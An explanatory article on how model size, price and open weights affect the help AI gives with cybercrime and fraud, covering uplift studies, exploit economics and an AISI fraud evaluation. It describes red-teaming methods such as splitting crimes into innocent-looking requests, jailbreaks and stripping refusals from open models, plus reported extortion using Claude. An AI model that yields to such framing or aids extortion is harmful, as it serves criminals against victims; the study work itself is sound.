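# How Model Scale Affects Help with Harmful Tasks, and the Economics of Misuse

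## What uplift means and how small models differ from large ones

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in response to instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell access to them, mostly for ordinary work. The same abilities are useful to criminals, because a model that can write a good sales email can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that finds bugs in software can help someone break into it. Developers, governments and academics therefore test how much models help with harmful tasks.

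Some models on sale fit on a laptop, while others need racks of specialised chips. A page of output can cost seventy times as much from an expensive model as from a cheap one. Developers publish a lot about how much better large models are at mathematics or programming. It is less clear how much more they help a fraudster, or whether the difference matters to someone motivated by money.

### Uplift and its baseline

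Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift in nearly the same way, as the advantage a determined user gets from a model over search engines, public documents and ordinary software. The condition used for comparison is called the baseline and is usually web search.

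In an invented example, three groups of 100 novices attempt the same task. With web search alone 20 succeed, with a small model 30, and with a large model 45. The large model's uplift over search is 25 percentage points. But if the small model is free and everybody already has it, people who lost the large model would use the small one rather than go back to search, so the uplift is 15 points. A study could also put its control group in a room with no internet, where perhaps 5 would succeed, and report an uplift of 40 points. That figure would be calculated correctly but close to useless, because hardly any real criminal lacks internet access.

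Both 25 and 15 are legitimate answers. The first measures how much AI has added to what novices can do, and the second measures the benefit of keeping the large model from them. The baseline also rises whenever a developer gives away a capable model, because people can then do more without the next one. The uplift from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can therefore shrink even if the model doesn't change.

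Some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it, which makes tasks with different scoring systems comparable. In the example, the large model's ratio against search is 45/20, or 2.25. The ratio is awkward when success is very rare, because going from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 counts as fivefold uplift, and going from none to any counts as infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite case as a warning flag, which is reasonable if a single success would be a catastrophe. For crimes that make money through many successes, the difference is usually more informative because each extra success brings in more money.

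The uplift ratios that developers have published need careful interpretation. Vaccaro and colleagues list results from a test in which Anthropic asked people to draft plans relating to biological weapons. The ratio was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and only the first was statistically significant. These results don't show that the bigger model helps and the smaller one doesn't. Anthropic did not give the number of participants, and the ratio of 1.7 may reflect a real effect that the trial was too small to detect. Neither ratio tests one model against the other, which a claim about size would require.

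Organisations also use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any gain in human performance as uplift, with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which applies the term to bad actors doing real harm. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Although the word suggests a gain, uplift can be zero or negative, and some studies find no gain.

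*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit account of the risk. For crime committed for profit, a study would then measure how much money criminals take and how much they spend. Most studies measure an earlier result, such as the quality of a plan or the number of flaws found.

### Testing people and testing models

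A human uplift trial assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results. This is the direct way to measure uplift, but it is slow. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The control group also needs careful design, because it normally keeps basic internet access, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes, and participants can still use a commercial chatbot at home.

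A proxy evaluation tests the model alone and treats the result as a stand-in for what a person could do with it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. One week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A trial with human subjects could not have produced results that quickly. In the assessment, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated corporate network and completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

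The stand-in can mislead in both directions. A novice may be unable to use a correct answer, or may not recognise a wrong one, and then the proxy overstates the help. A skilled person may rescue a model that has got stuck, and then it understates it. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want three conditions in every study: the person alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and the two together. (They also write of "proxy tasks", meaning harmless tasks that replace dangerous ones in an experiment, which is a separate idea.)

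The gap between trial and proxy probably narrows as models do more of the work themselves. If a model carries out an attack from start to finish, the person adds little, and testing the model alone comes close to testing the attack. The remaining doubt is how realistic the target was, since the simulated network had no defenders.

### Small, cheap and open

A model's parameters are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that determine its output. Their number, along with the computing power used in training, is the usual measure of a model's size, or scale. Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a few of the model's many blocks work on any given piece of text. The parameters in use at one moment are called active parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion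 (about 3%) are active. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

The number of active parameters determines how much computation each word takes, and so largely determines the running cost. The total number determines what hardware can hold the model, because all the parameters have to be in memory. Kimi K3 activates only 16 of its 896 main experts at a time, but its developer, Moonshot, still recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips (Kimi, 2026).

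DeepSeek's comparison of V4-Flash with the larger V4-Pro helps show what size adds, because the two models share a design and a release date. V4-Flash does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. On reasoning, it gets comparable results if it can write out more intermediate text before it answers. On tasks where the model acts over many steps, it matches V4-Pro on several benchmarks but falls behind on the hardest ones. If harmful tasks follow the same pattern, a small model should be nearly as good as a large one at writing a persuasive email but much worse at a long intrusion into a network. This is a guess from general benchmarks, and harmful tasks need their own tests.

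Comparisons between models released at different times are much less reliable. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats the base version of its predecessor, V3.2, on most benchmarks, with fewer active parameters. Because a small new model can be better than a large old one, a study that compares the two measures progress over time as much as the effect of size.

Developers charge by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* describes as the smallest unit of text a model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. They quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The table applies those rates to an invented job with one million tokens of input and 200,000 of output. The prices for the two closed models come from *Model Drop*, in the newsletter handyai (2026), and both developers have since released newer models.

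| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million tokens (in / out) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | open | 284 billion | 13 billion | $0.22 / $0.66 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $0.66 / $1.98 | $1.06 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $3 / $15 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | closed | not published | not published | $5 / $30 | $11.00 |
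| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | closed | not published | not published | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |

(The DeepSeek prices are off-peak rates from September 2026, which double at busy hours. The others date from July. None includes the discount for text that the service has already processed.)

V4-Pro is very large but cheap. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters and costs nearly six times as much for the same job, so size explains only part of the price difference. The rest is a commercial decision that can change suddenly. DeepSeek earlier charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, less than half the later off-peak rate. List prices can also make a small model seem cheaper to use than it is. V4-Flash costs exactly a third as much per token as V4-Pro, so it saves nothing if it needs three times as many tokens to reach the same answer.

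AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through an interface controlled by its developer, who can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the filters and withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and AISI adds that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Anyone may run the model, but few people own the 64 accelerators needed, so most users will presumably rent access from someone who does.

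Small, cheap and open are three different properties, but people often use "small" for all of them. Developers of closed models tend not to publish their models' sizes, so researchers use price as a rough guide to size, and the table gives an idea of how rough it is.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Everything so far concerns capability. Models also have safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop them from helping with harm. Because of these safeguards, a larger model can give less help with a harmful task than a smaller one.

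Go back to the invented novices, of whom 20 in 100 succeed with search, 30 with the small model and 45 with the large one. Now suppose that the large model refuses four requests in five, and that anyone it refuses goes back to search. If *c* is the success rate when the model helps, *b* the baseline and *w* the share of requests it accepts, then

uplift = *w* × (*c* − *b*).

If the large model accepts 20% of requests and gives 25 points of uplift on each, its average uplift is 0.2 × 25, or 5 points per request. The small model accepts every request and gives 10 points. The large model gives more uplift on average only if it accepts more than 40% of requests. A researcher who tested both models as sold would correctly find that the small one helps criminals twice as much, but the test wouldn't show the effect of size because the models also refuse at different rates.

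This happens with real scores too. Moonshot ran an in-house programming test of 80 tasks, some related to security, and Kimi reports 72.9 for K3 and 64.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's safeguards blocked 10 of the tasks. If those counted as failures and all tasks carried equal weight, Sol scored about 74 on the other 70. K3's apparent lead is therefore doubtful, although Sol's score on 70 tasks can't be fairly compared with K3's score on all 80.

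The cleaner approach is to measure the two things separately, as CAISI did in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI tested capability using versions of the American models with their external filters switched off, and tested safeguards using the public versions. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of 10 tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved developing exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a software flaw. So *w* varies with the kind of request, and a refusal rate from one set of questions may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

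Refusals matter less in the long run for open-weight models. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because someone who runs the model privately can remove the refusals. Capability is therefore the more important measure for these models. For a closed model, refusal rates matter too, as long as the safeguards hold.

For each case below, the questions are how much the model's size or price changed the result and how that affected an attacker's income and costs. The success rate alone can't answer the second question. If each novice's attempt used one job from the table, at V4-Flash's price for the small model and Claude Fable 5's for the large one, the large model's 15 extra successes would cost about $131 each. A criminal who made less than that from each extra success would be better off with the small model.

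## When a cheaper attack becomes profitable

A criminal who pays $131 for each extra success needs to know what a success earns. For attacks on computers, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce the question to one line of arithmetic:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

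A vulnerability is a flaw in software. The assumed attacker is a competent criminal group, short of money and staff, that wants as much profit as possible and doesn't care who its victims are. Profit per exploit is what the group makes from one victim after paying to turn access to a machine into money. The group pays the cost at the end of the equation once, before the first victim, and that cost is about the same whether the exploit reaches a hundred people or a million.

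That fixed cost pushes criminals towards popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, because somebody still has to understand the program before they can break it. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 1% of users fall victim.

| | Popular program, human work | Obscure program, human work | Obscure program, model's work |
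|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit per victim | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the exploit | $500,000 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Value of the attack | $500,000 | −$19,000 | $800 |
| Break-even profit per victim | $5 | $200 | $2 |

The break-even point is the yield at which an attack earns what it costs. A human team attacking the obscure program would need $200 from each victim, so it leaves the program alone even if the flaw is easy to find. With a model doing the work for $200, the attack makes a small profit. The group would need 625 such programs to match the popular one. Two days of a programmer's time at $50 an hour would use up the profit on any of them, so the argument depends on automating nearly all the work.

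Generic ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, follows from the same arithmetic. It works without any knowledge of the victim, because almost everyone wants their files back. Its weakness is visible in the older model from which Carlini and colleagues adapted their equation. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, show that a victim should pay a ransom *r* only if

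*r* ≤ *L* / *b*,

where *L* is the loss from permanently losing data and *b* is the effort put into backups. Doubling the backup effort halves the most an attacker can charge. A secret is different, since no backup stops someone from publishing it.

### Breadth or depth

Most attackers have to choose between reaching many people, as with a phishing email sent to a million addresses, and studying a few, as with a message written for one finance director after a week of research. Carlini and colleagues call these breadth and depth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, makes a similar distinction based on cost. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, an attack scales when *C*(2*N*) is far less than 2*C*(*N*), as with spam, but not when it takes effort for each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that a targeted attacker reaches so few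 people that each must be worth much more than average, and that this value must be visible from outside. Ordinary people are therefore somewhat protected, because researching them individually isn't worth an attacker's time.

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make attacks both cheaper and more lucrative. To cut costs, a model could look for easy flaws in thousands of programs that no human has audited. To raise income, it could read everything on a victim's machine and work out what that person would pay the most for, which is unlikely to be the return of their files.

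A tailored attack still wouldn't scale in Herley's strict sense, because reading twice as many mailboxes costs twice as much. But if reading each mailbox costs cents or dollars instead of taking days of a criminal's time, most people will no longer be safe just because the attack doesn't scale.

### The price of a password

Carlini and colleagues searched the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages sent and received by 150 Enron employees. They compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional tool for finding confidential data in files. The conventional tool cost about $1.50 and found slightly over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. One language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were passwords. The cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole collection,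 or 40 to 67 cents per employee.

The model is clearly better, but it costs at least forty times as much. Whether it is profitable depends on what the additional passwords are worth. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value at $0.40 per password, or $4.48 per credit card number. (The rounded figures give 20 to 33 cents per password, so they presumably used exact counts.) The threshold is probably higher for card numbers because the emails contain fewer of them, so the same cost is spread over fewer finds.

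These values assume that human checking is free. If someone earning $15 an hour spends a minute on each flagged item, checking adds 25 cents per item. The conventional tool flags about 430 items to deliver 300 passwords, and the model flags about 630 to deliver 600. With checking included, the conventional search costs about $109 and the model's search $218 to $258. The average cost per password is then 36 cents for the conventional tool and 36 to 43 cents for the model. Even at this low wage, including the cost of checking brings the averages close together, despite a forty-fold difference in computing cost.

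The comparison between tools is more informative than the count. The test doesn't establish that a stolen password is worth 40 cents, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the sums probably don't apply to modern email, since people share passwords by email much less than they did around 2002.

Their evidence on price is stronger. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, found passwords with higher precision than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. At the old price, a $60 search would have cost about $6,000, and each additional password would have cost about $20. This mostly compares model generations, so it can't isolate the effect of size, but the reason doesn't matter to a criminal because the cheap model is good enough for the job.

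When Carlini and colleagues had models read each employee's correspondence as a whole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No other model did this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per employee if the total were $3,000. So in 2025 the cheapest models could already find short, recognisable secrets, but the blackmail that the argument relies on needed a much more expensive model.

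### Rarely used software

Carlini and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers confirmed 19 of these, including three with high-severity flaws. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed extension and $90 per extension with a high-severity flaw.

This covers only part of the cost in the equation. The model couldn't build working exploits, and the researchers checked all 54 reports by hand. If each check took an hour at $50, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times the bill for the model. Each serious flaw would then cost $990, and an attacker would need about a dollar from every user of the extension to break even. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack uneconomic, and noted that companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 to people who reported this type of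 flaw.

A cheaper model would have lowered the total cost only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs $0.22. If V4-Flash found the same flaws and input made up most of the bill, the $270 run would cost about $20, but the total including human checking would fall by only 8%. The model's price starts to matter when the model can also do the checking, which Carlini and colleagues expected to happen.

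### Failed attempts

Carlini and colleagues think a language model's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, they write, the value of the attack falls by only 10%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes the attacker similarly and also treats failures as no real constraint. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, claims only that failures hurt attackers less than defenders.

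The modest claim is easier to defend. Herley insists that an attacker's average gain has to include the failures, and that the costs have to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. A fuller version of the equation would be

value = *n* × (*s* × *g* − *c*) − *F* − *q* × *P*.

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *s* the share that succeed, *g* what the criminal keeps from a success, *c* the cost of an attempt, and *F* the fixed cost of the exploit. The last term is the chance of arrest, *q*, times the criminal's loss from an arrest, *P*. Failures reduce income in proportion, as Carlini and colleagues assume, but they reduce profit by a larger proportion unless *c* is close to zero. If a success brings $10 and an attempt costs $4, a 10% failure rate cuts the profit per attempt from $6 to $5, and a 60% failure rate cuts it to zero.

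High failure rates are realistic. Nearly two thirds of the flagged browser extensions were false alarms. In another test, Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million web images for sensitive financial documents, at about a cent per image. It flagged 210, and 12 were real. The search cost roughly $10,000, or over $800 per real document, before any attempt to make money from them.

Herley attributes results like this to the rarity of good victims. If one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, then he must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else, and few signs are that reliable. Herley (2012) finds in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that as good victims become rarer, the fraction of them that a criminal can profitably attack drops dramatically. Models may help criminals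 find good victims because they can read a lot about each person cheaply, but the criminal also pays for reading about the people who would yield no profit.

Some failures also cost the attacker more than the attempt itself. Carlini and colleagues note that if malware messages a victim's contacts, a single suspicious recipient can warn the victim, and the attacker then loses access to the machine. Defenders can also raise attackers' costs deliberately. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes decoy systems that remember each intruder and show them a consistent fake environment, and argues that defenders should judge a decoy by how much it costs the attacker relative to the defender.

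### Getting paid and getting caught

Carlini and colleagues include the cost of turning access into money in "profit per exploit" but don't estimate it. Their equation leaves out laundering and arrest. These factors can determine whether a crime is worth committing. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers from a stolen account, so a thief needs accomplices to move the money on, and accomplices are harder to find than passwords. If a shortage of accomplices already limits a thief's income, a model that doubles the supply of passwords won't double that income.

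With extortion, the criminal doesn't risk a bank reversing the payment, but needs a victim who will pay. Coveware (2026), a firm that advises victims of extortion, describes a campaign by the criminal group Cl0p against users of Accellion software. The exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. The campaign hit more than 100 organisations, about a quarter of them paid, and Coveware thinks Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars. If the exploit cost $300,000 and the income was $20 million, a free exploit would have raised the profit by less than 2%. Cheaper exploits barely matter to a campaign this successful, but they can make it worth carrying out attacks that are currently unprofitable.

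Victims' willingness to pay matters much more, and it has been falling. Among Coveware's clients, the share who paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting it was down to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware calls this historically low and says that victims are increasingly unsure what will happen after they pay. Their doubt is reasonable, because a criminal who promises to delete stolen data can keep a copy, whereas a decryption key is at least something the victim receives. According to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*, some groups may return to encryption for this reason. That would count against the prediction that stealing data will earn more than encrypting it.

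It doesn't refute the prediction, because most of those thefts were not tailored to the victim in the way Carlini and colleagues imagine. Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) also reports that the average ransom payment rose 176% in the same quarter, to $1.9 million, partly because of a few very high payments over stolen data. A small number of victims evidently have secrets worth a great deal to them, and criminals could use a model that reads everything to find those secrets. Anthropic (2025) described an extortionist who had already tried this, using its Claude Code tool against at least 17 organisations and having the model set ransom demands based on the victims' stolen financial records. Some demands exceeded $500,000, though the victims may not have paid them.

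Anthropic banned the accounts involved, a risk of using a closed model that is not reflected in list prices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other attackers who ran Claude on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, in one case for a month. The victim then pays for the computing, so the attacker's *c* in the fuller equation is lower than the list price.

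Both equations also describe a single attack, so they don't predict how much crime there will be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, and compares the result with and without AI. If cheap models double the number of attackers and each tries three times as often, the number of attacks rises sixfold. The new attackers would also compete with one another, and a larger supply of stolen passwords would presumably lower their price, perhaps below the break-even value that attracted the new attackers.

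### Claims that newer models have overtaken

Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were "not yet good at finding novel zero-day exploits in popular software", meaning attacks that use flaws the software's makers don't know about. That was out of date within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini has also changed his assessment. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports a 2026 talk in which he described several serious flaws that Claude had found in Linux and said he had never found one of that kind before.

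Models can now also build the exploits. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had recently patched. Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, crashed the system using 15 of the flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview, but completed no exploits. A test that measured only this first step, crashing the system, would have made the two models look similarly capable.

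These results change the argument about obscure software. If the exploit for the popular program in the table cost $2,000 instead of $500,000, that attack would make a profit of $998,000, about as much as 1,250 attacks on obscure programs. Carlini and colleagues expected models to make it profitable to attack programs that humans ignore, and cheap models may still do that. A frontier model also lowers the fixed cost of attacking popular programs, which always brought in more income. However, an exploit for a patched flaw works only on machines that haven't installed the patch, and Xiao and colleagues note that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

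Carlini and colleagues thought models were unlikely to give much help to well-resourced government hackers, a third claim that has also held up poorly. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The report shows that professionals found Claude useful, but it doesn't measure uplift because it doesn't compare the group with one working without a model.

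The paper's conclusion that its attacks were "likely still too expensive to be profitable" is harder to assess. Models have become cheaper and better, which helps criminals, but nobody has published accounts from a criminal group that would show whether such attacks make money. Anthropic does now say that obscurity no longer protects a system, because a model can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar setup.

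### Defenders with the same tools

Anything that makes software flaws cheaper to find also helps the people who fix them. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, expect AI to make cybercrime cheaper and more rewarding, but also to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. They reason that the side already ahead has less to gain. This hypothesis has no data behind it, but defenders did get an early start with Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws in important software under Project Glasswing, a programme that aims to get them fixed.

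The head start went mainly to large organisations. *Who Pays?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that about fifty critical-infrastructure organisations had access in the first two months, and later about 200. It expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says such firms are exposed because they have spent little on security, assuming that attackers had too little reason to target them. That assumption was reasonable when attacking them would have cost more than it earned, but it becomes less so as attacks get cheaper.

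Cost doesn't fully explain why browser extensions remain vulnerable. The scan by Carlini and colleagues cost $1.35 per extension, which any developer could afford, and developers, unlike attackers, don't need to build an exploit. Yet when the researchers wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, only one replied and fixed the flaw.

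## Fraud advice from fourteen models

Fraud needs a story that the victim will believe rather than a software flaw, and a beginner might ask a language model how to go about it. In February 2026, AISI published *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, which tested how much useful advice that person would get. Mai, Gausen and colleagues put questions about three crimes to 14 models and graded 20,088 answers. Most answers were about as useful as a basic web search or worse. The most usable advice came from one of the smallest models, a version of Meta's Llama altered so that it seldom refuses.

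The results of AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* support a weaker claim than the one made in a blog post about the study. The post concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk", where safety alignment means the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If that is right, a fraudster gains nothing from a bigger model.

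### Three crimes in twelve prompts

In a romance scam, the offender starts a false relationship online and then asks for money. In CEO impersonation, the offender poses as the head of a company, typically to get an employee to make a payment. The third crime, identity theft, was the most technical of the three as the researchers set it up. They wrote a version of each crime for three types of offender: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group.

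Every conversation had 12 prompts, which followed the crime from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and expanding the operation. AISI says most such tests ask a single question. A conversation is more realistic, because people ask follow-up questions and because a model may not detect that a series of reasonable requests adds up to a fraud. Police and policy specialists checked the prompts against what they had seen in practice. But the researchers fixed the prompts in advance, so they couldn't rephrase a question after a poor answer, as a real fraudster would.

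Mai and colleagues presented each crime in two framings, one openly criminal and one that split the crime into requests that looked innocent. They also tried jailbreaks, which are general instructions meant to stop a model from refusing.

Three crimes, three offenders, 12 prompts and two framings make 216 prompts. The researchers repeated these across models, settings and jailbreak conditions, bringing the total to 20,088. With a total that large, Mai and colleagues could estimate their main result to within 0.2 percentage points either way, but that precision applies only to these three crimes. They mention but didn't test forged documents, which feature in 30% of false applications for bank accounts.

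Five of the models came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from xAI. Four were versions of models from the French company Mistral, and one was the Llama. The Llama, with 8 billion parameters, and a version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion, were uncensored, meaning that someone had altered these open-weight models to remove most refusals.

### Who graded the answers

Mai and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures how directly someone could use the answer in a fraud, and information access measures how much it improves on a basic web search. A refusal scores 1, and an answer equivalent to basic web information scores 2. The researchers count scores of 2 or below as low. The highest scores go to answers that are ready to use or show specialised insight.

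An automated grader scored the answers. Law enforcement and policy experts helped check it by reviewing the scoring rules, supplying examples for each threshold and grading some answers themselves. The grader's scores correlated strongly with human scores on actionability but agreed less well on information access. This is unsurprising, because anyone can judge whether a message is ready to send by reading it, but judging information access also requires knowing what a search would have found.

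Correlation is a fairly lenient check. A grader that scored every answer one point too low would correlate perfectly with the experts but still put many useful answers in the low group. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact share of low scores.

Mai and colleagues warn that the grader may also have scored some answers too high. In one of their examples, an uncensored model helping with a fake dating profile told the user to be "authentic and honest" and not to invent a persona. The answer scored 4 for actionability. The researchers use it to show that traces of safety training remain after a model stops refusing, but at least that part of the answer would be useless to a scammer.

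### Mostly low scores

Across all models, 88.5% of answers scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access, so models gave useful facts more often than something people could use straight away. The uncensored models produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% for all models.

The table shows average scores for four of the models when the requests looked innocent. Mai and colleagues estimated the scores with a regression, which averages over the crimes, offenders and jailbreak conditions.

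| Model | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.08 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 3.26 | 2.85 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest of the 14 models on both scales. The Llama model scored highest on actionability, but Mistral Medium, a commercial model with its usual safeguards, scored highest on information access, at 3.11.

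Mai and colleagues write that even the most helpful models rarely scored above 2. This can't be true of the uncensored Llama when the requests looked innocent, because its answers averaged 3.26. If the highest possible score is 6, at least 31% of them must have scored above 2. "Limited help" fairly describes the whole set of answers, most of which came from models with working safeguards, but it understates what a fraudster could get by choosing the most helpful model.

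Making requests look innocent also raised the average scores much higher, by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The effect was greatest for identity theft, where models refused almost all openly criminal requests. Jailbreaks had no detectable effect, and the type of offender had very little.

To compare these factors, the researchers took the gap between the highest and lowest effects their regression estimated for each. For actionability, the gap was 4.82 between models, 2.86 between framings, 1.92 between crimes and 0.35 between offenders. (The units are log-odds, so only the relative sizes mean much here.) For information access, the gaps for models and framings were about equal, at 2.98 and 3.00. The comparison favours the models a little, because the highest and lowest of 14 estimates tend to lie further apart than two estimates do. The large gap between models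 shows that the choice of model matters, but not whether size, age, training data, safeguards or some other difference between the products is responsible.

### Unable or unwilling

Mai and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or release date, and suggested that factors such as safety training "may influence" how much a model helps. In the blog post, this suggestion became a claim about what determines risk.

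There is good evidence that refusals vary a great deal between models of similar size. *A multi-turn framework* has no results for the ordinary version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested it on a different set of 300 harmful prompts. The ordinary Llama complied with two of them (0.67%), while the slightly smaller Mistral 7B complied with 91%, a difference that size can't explain. The ordinary Llama's low rate also suggests that the uncensored Llama scores high because it lacks refusals, since the ordinary version would presumably have refused most of the openly criminal requests.

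The two uncensored models also provide some support for AISI. The 24-billion-parameter model scored lower on actionability than the 8-billion-parameter model. But they come from different developers and may not have been uncensored equally thoroughly, so this single comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

AISI's average scores also mix capability with refusals, as in the example of the novices. If *w* is again the share of requests a model accepts, and *c* is now its average score on those requests, then, since a refusal scores 1,

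average score = (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × *c*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score of 1.45 could equally come from a model that accepts half of the requests and gives poor answers that score 1.9, or from one that accepts one request in ten and gives excellent answers that score 5.5. The first model wouldn't be much help to a fraudster even when it accepted a request. The second would be by far the most capable adviser in the study, and only its refusals would limit its help.

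Separating the effect of size from the effect of safeguards would require testing large and small models, each with and without safeguards. The study's two uncensored models were both small, and its frontier models all had safeguards, so size and safeguards varied together. If greater size made the advice better and stronger safeguards made it rarer, the two effects could cancel out and produce the lack of pattern that the researchers saw. The closest the study comes to a controlled comparison is between the uncensored and ordinary versions of Mistral Small, which have the same number of parameters. But those versions came from releases five months apart, and comparing them could only show the effect of safeguards at one size.

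Some results suggest that capability does matter. Mistral Medium scored higher than the uncensored Llama on information access, 3.11 to 2.85, even though it had safeguards and the Llama didn't. Mistral hasn't published the model's size, but it is almost certainly much larger than 8 billion parameters. Large models should do best on information access, because small models tend to contain less knowledge, as DeepSeek found when it compared its own two models. But the difference is modest, and the automated grader was less reliable on this scale, so this is only weak evidence.

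Another hint comes from the six models that could write out intermediate reasoning before they answered. Within that group, longer reasoning went with more help on both scales. AISI's blog post says there was no trend with extended reasoning. That is roughly true of comparisons between models, since the reasoning models as a group gave only modest help, but it leaves out the pattern within the group. However, longer reasoning may be a result of helping rather than a cause of it, since a model that decides to refuse can stop reasoning early.

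The effect of web search is also unclear. The version of o4-mini with search scored lower than the version without it. It would be odd for search to make the model less capable, and Mai and colleagues say that the search version may have had additional safeguards.

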